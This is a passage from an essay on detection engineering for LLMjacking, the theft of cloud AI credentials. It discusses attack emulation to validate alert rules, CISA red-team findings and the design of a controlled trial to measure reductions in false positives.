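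Practitioners describe such failures as common. SANS published an account of an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes (codes that identify particular files), which those logs don't contain. The data was arriving and the search ran normally, but it could never have found anything. Perez (2026) reports in *Building a Detection Foundation* that companies often say they have Windows auditing turned on without knowing what it records. Each account reflects one person's observations, so they don't establish how often the problem occurs.

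The CloudTrail fault of July 2024 is a better example for GenAI workloads. It left Sysdig's rule for detecting stolen-key tests with no errors to match. Nobody had changed the rule, so reviewing it would not have revealed the problem. Emulating the key test daily would probably have exposed the fault within a day, because the team would have known that its invalid request had failed and seen that the rule didn't fire.

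Emulation can also test what happens after an alert. In August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of red-team tests at two critical infrastructure organisations. The red team used similar methods at both, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). At one, a water and wastewater organisation, analysts isolated the first infected workstations within 2 to 20 minutes. The other, a government services organisation, didn't detect the intrusion, even though the red team's activity had set off alerts.

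Thousands of false positives, many rated more severe, had buried those alerts. Defenders dismissed one real alert because they couldn't find out who owned the server. Testing the rules in a quiet account could have shown that they worked, but testing in production showed that the organisation couldn't act on the alerts. These were general networks with some cloud systems, and two organisations are too few to show what caused the difference. Still, a SOC with many false positives could miss an LLMjacking alert in the same way.

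Emulation can also make it safer to reduce false positives by other means. Version 3 of the LLMjacking rule missed two intruders because it excluded the evaluation tool whose credentials they had stolen. If the team had replayed the attack with those credentials after adding the exclusion, it would have seen that the rule no longer raised an alert. It could then have narrowed the exclusion, for example to calls from the tool's usual address. The team would still use its ordinary logs to see how much false alerts had fallen.

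### How to measure the effect on false positives

A company can start by comparing its detection rules from before the emulation with the versions its engineers rewrote afterwards. It saves a month of production logs and runs both versions of each rule on them. Because the logs are the same, changes in traffic can't explain any difference in the results. But the engineers might have made the same improvements just by reading their alerts, so this comparison can't show that emulation was responsible.

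Testing whether emulation reduces false alerts would take a trial with a control group. Researchers could recruit companies with applications on Bedrock, give them the same detection rules, and record their false alerts for two months before dividing them at random into two groups. Engineers in both groups would spend four hours a week improving their rules with alerts and stored logs, but one group would use part of that time for emulation. If the hours were unequal, the trial might only show that extra work on rules reduces false alerts.

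Cunningham and Feffer ask defenders who try their method to track false positives, analysts' workload and missed detections, and the trial should measure all three. The main result should be the number of false alerts per million Bedrock events. Precision would be a poor choice because it also depends on the number of real attacks. The analysts who classify the alerts shouldn't know which group a company is in, and alerts triggered by the emulations shouldn't count.

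An outside team would also run the same hidden attacks at every company, including variants that neither group had practised. Without these attacks, a company could get an excellent result by switching off its rules. The trial should last at least six months after the groups begin their work, so that it includes new models and changes to agents, both of which can set off false alerts.

A trial of attack emulation would have to compare companies rather than individual alerts, because one badly written rule can produce thousands of alerts with the same cause. If false alert rates typically rise or fall by a factor of about 1.6 during the trial for unrelated reasons, about 25 companies in each group would give a roughly 80% chance of detecting a one-third reduction in false alerts due to emulation.

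If false alerts fell by the same amount in both groups, the time spent on the rules would probably explain the drop. If the emulation group also caught more of the hidden attacks, emulation would have improved recall without further reducing false alerts. To support Torkura's claim, false alerts would have to fall more in the emulation group, with no loss of recall.
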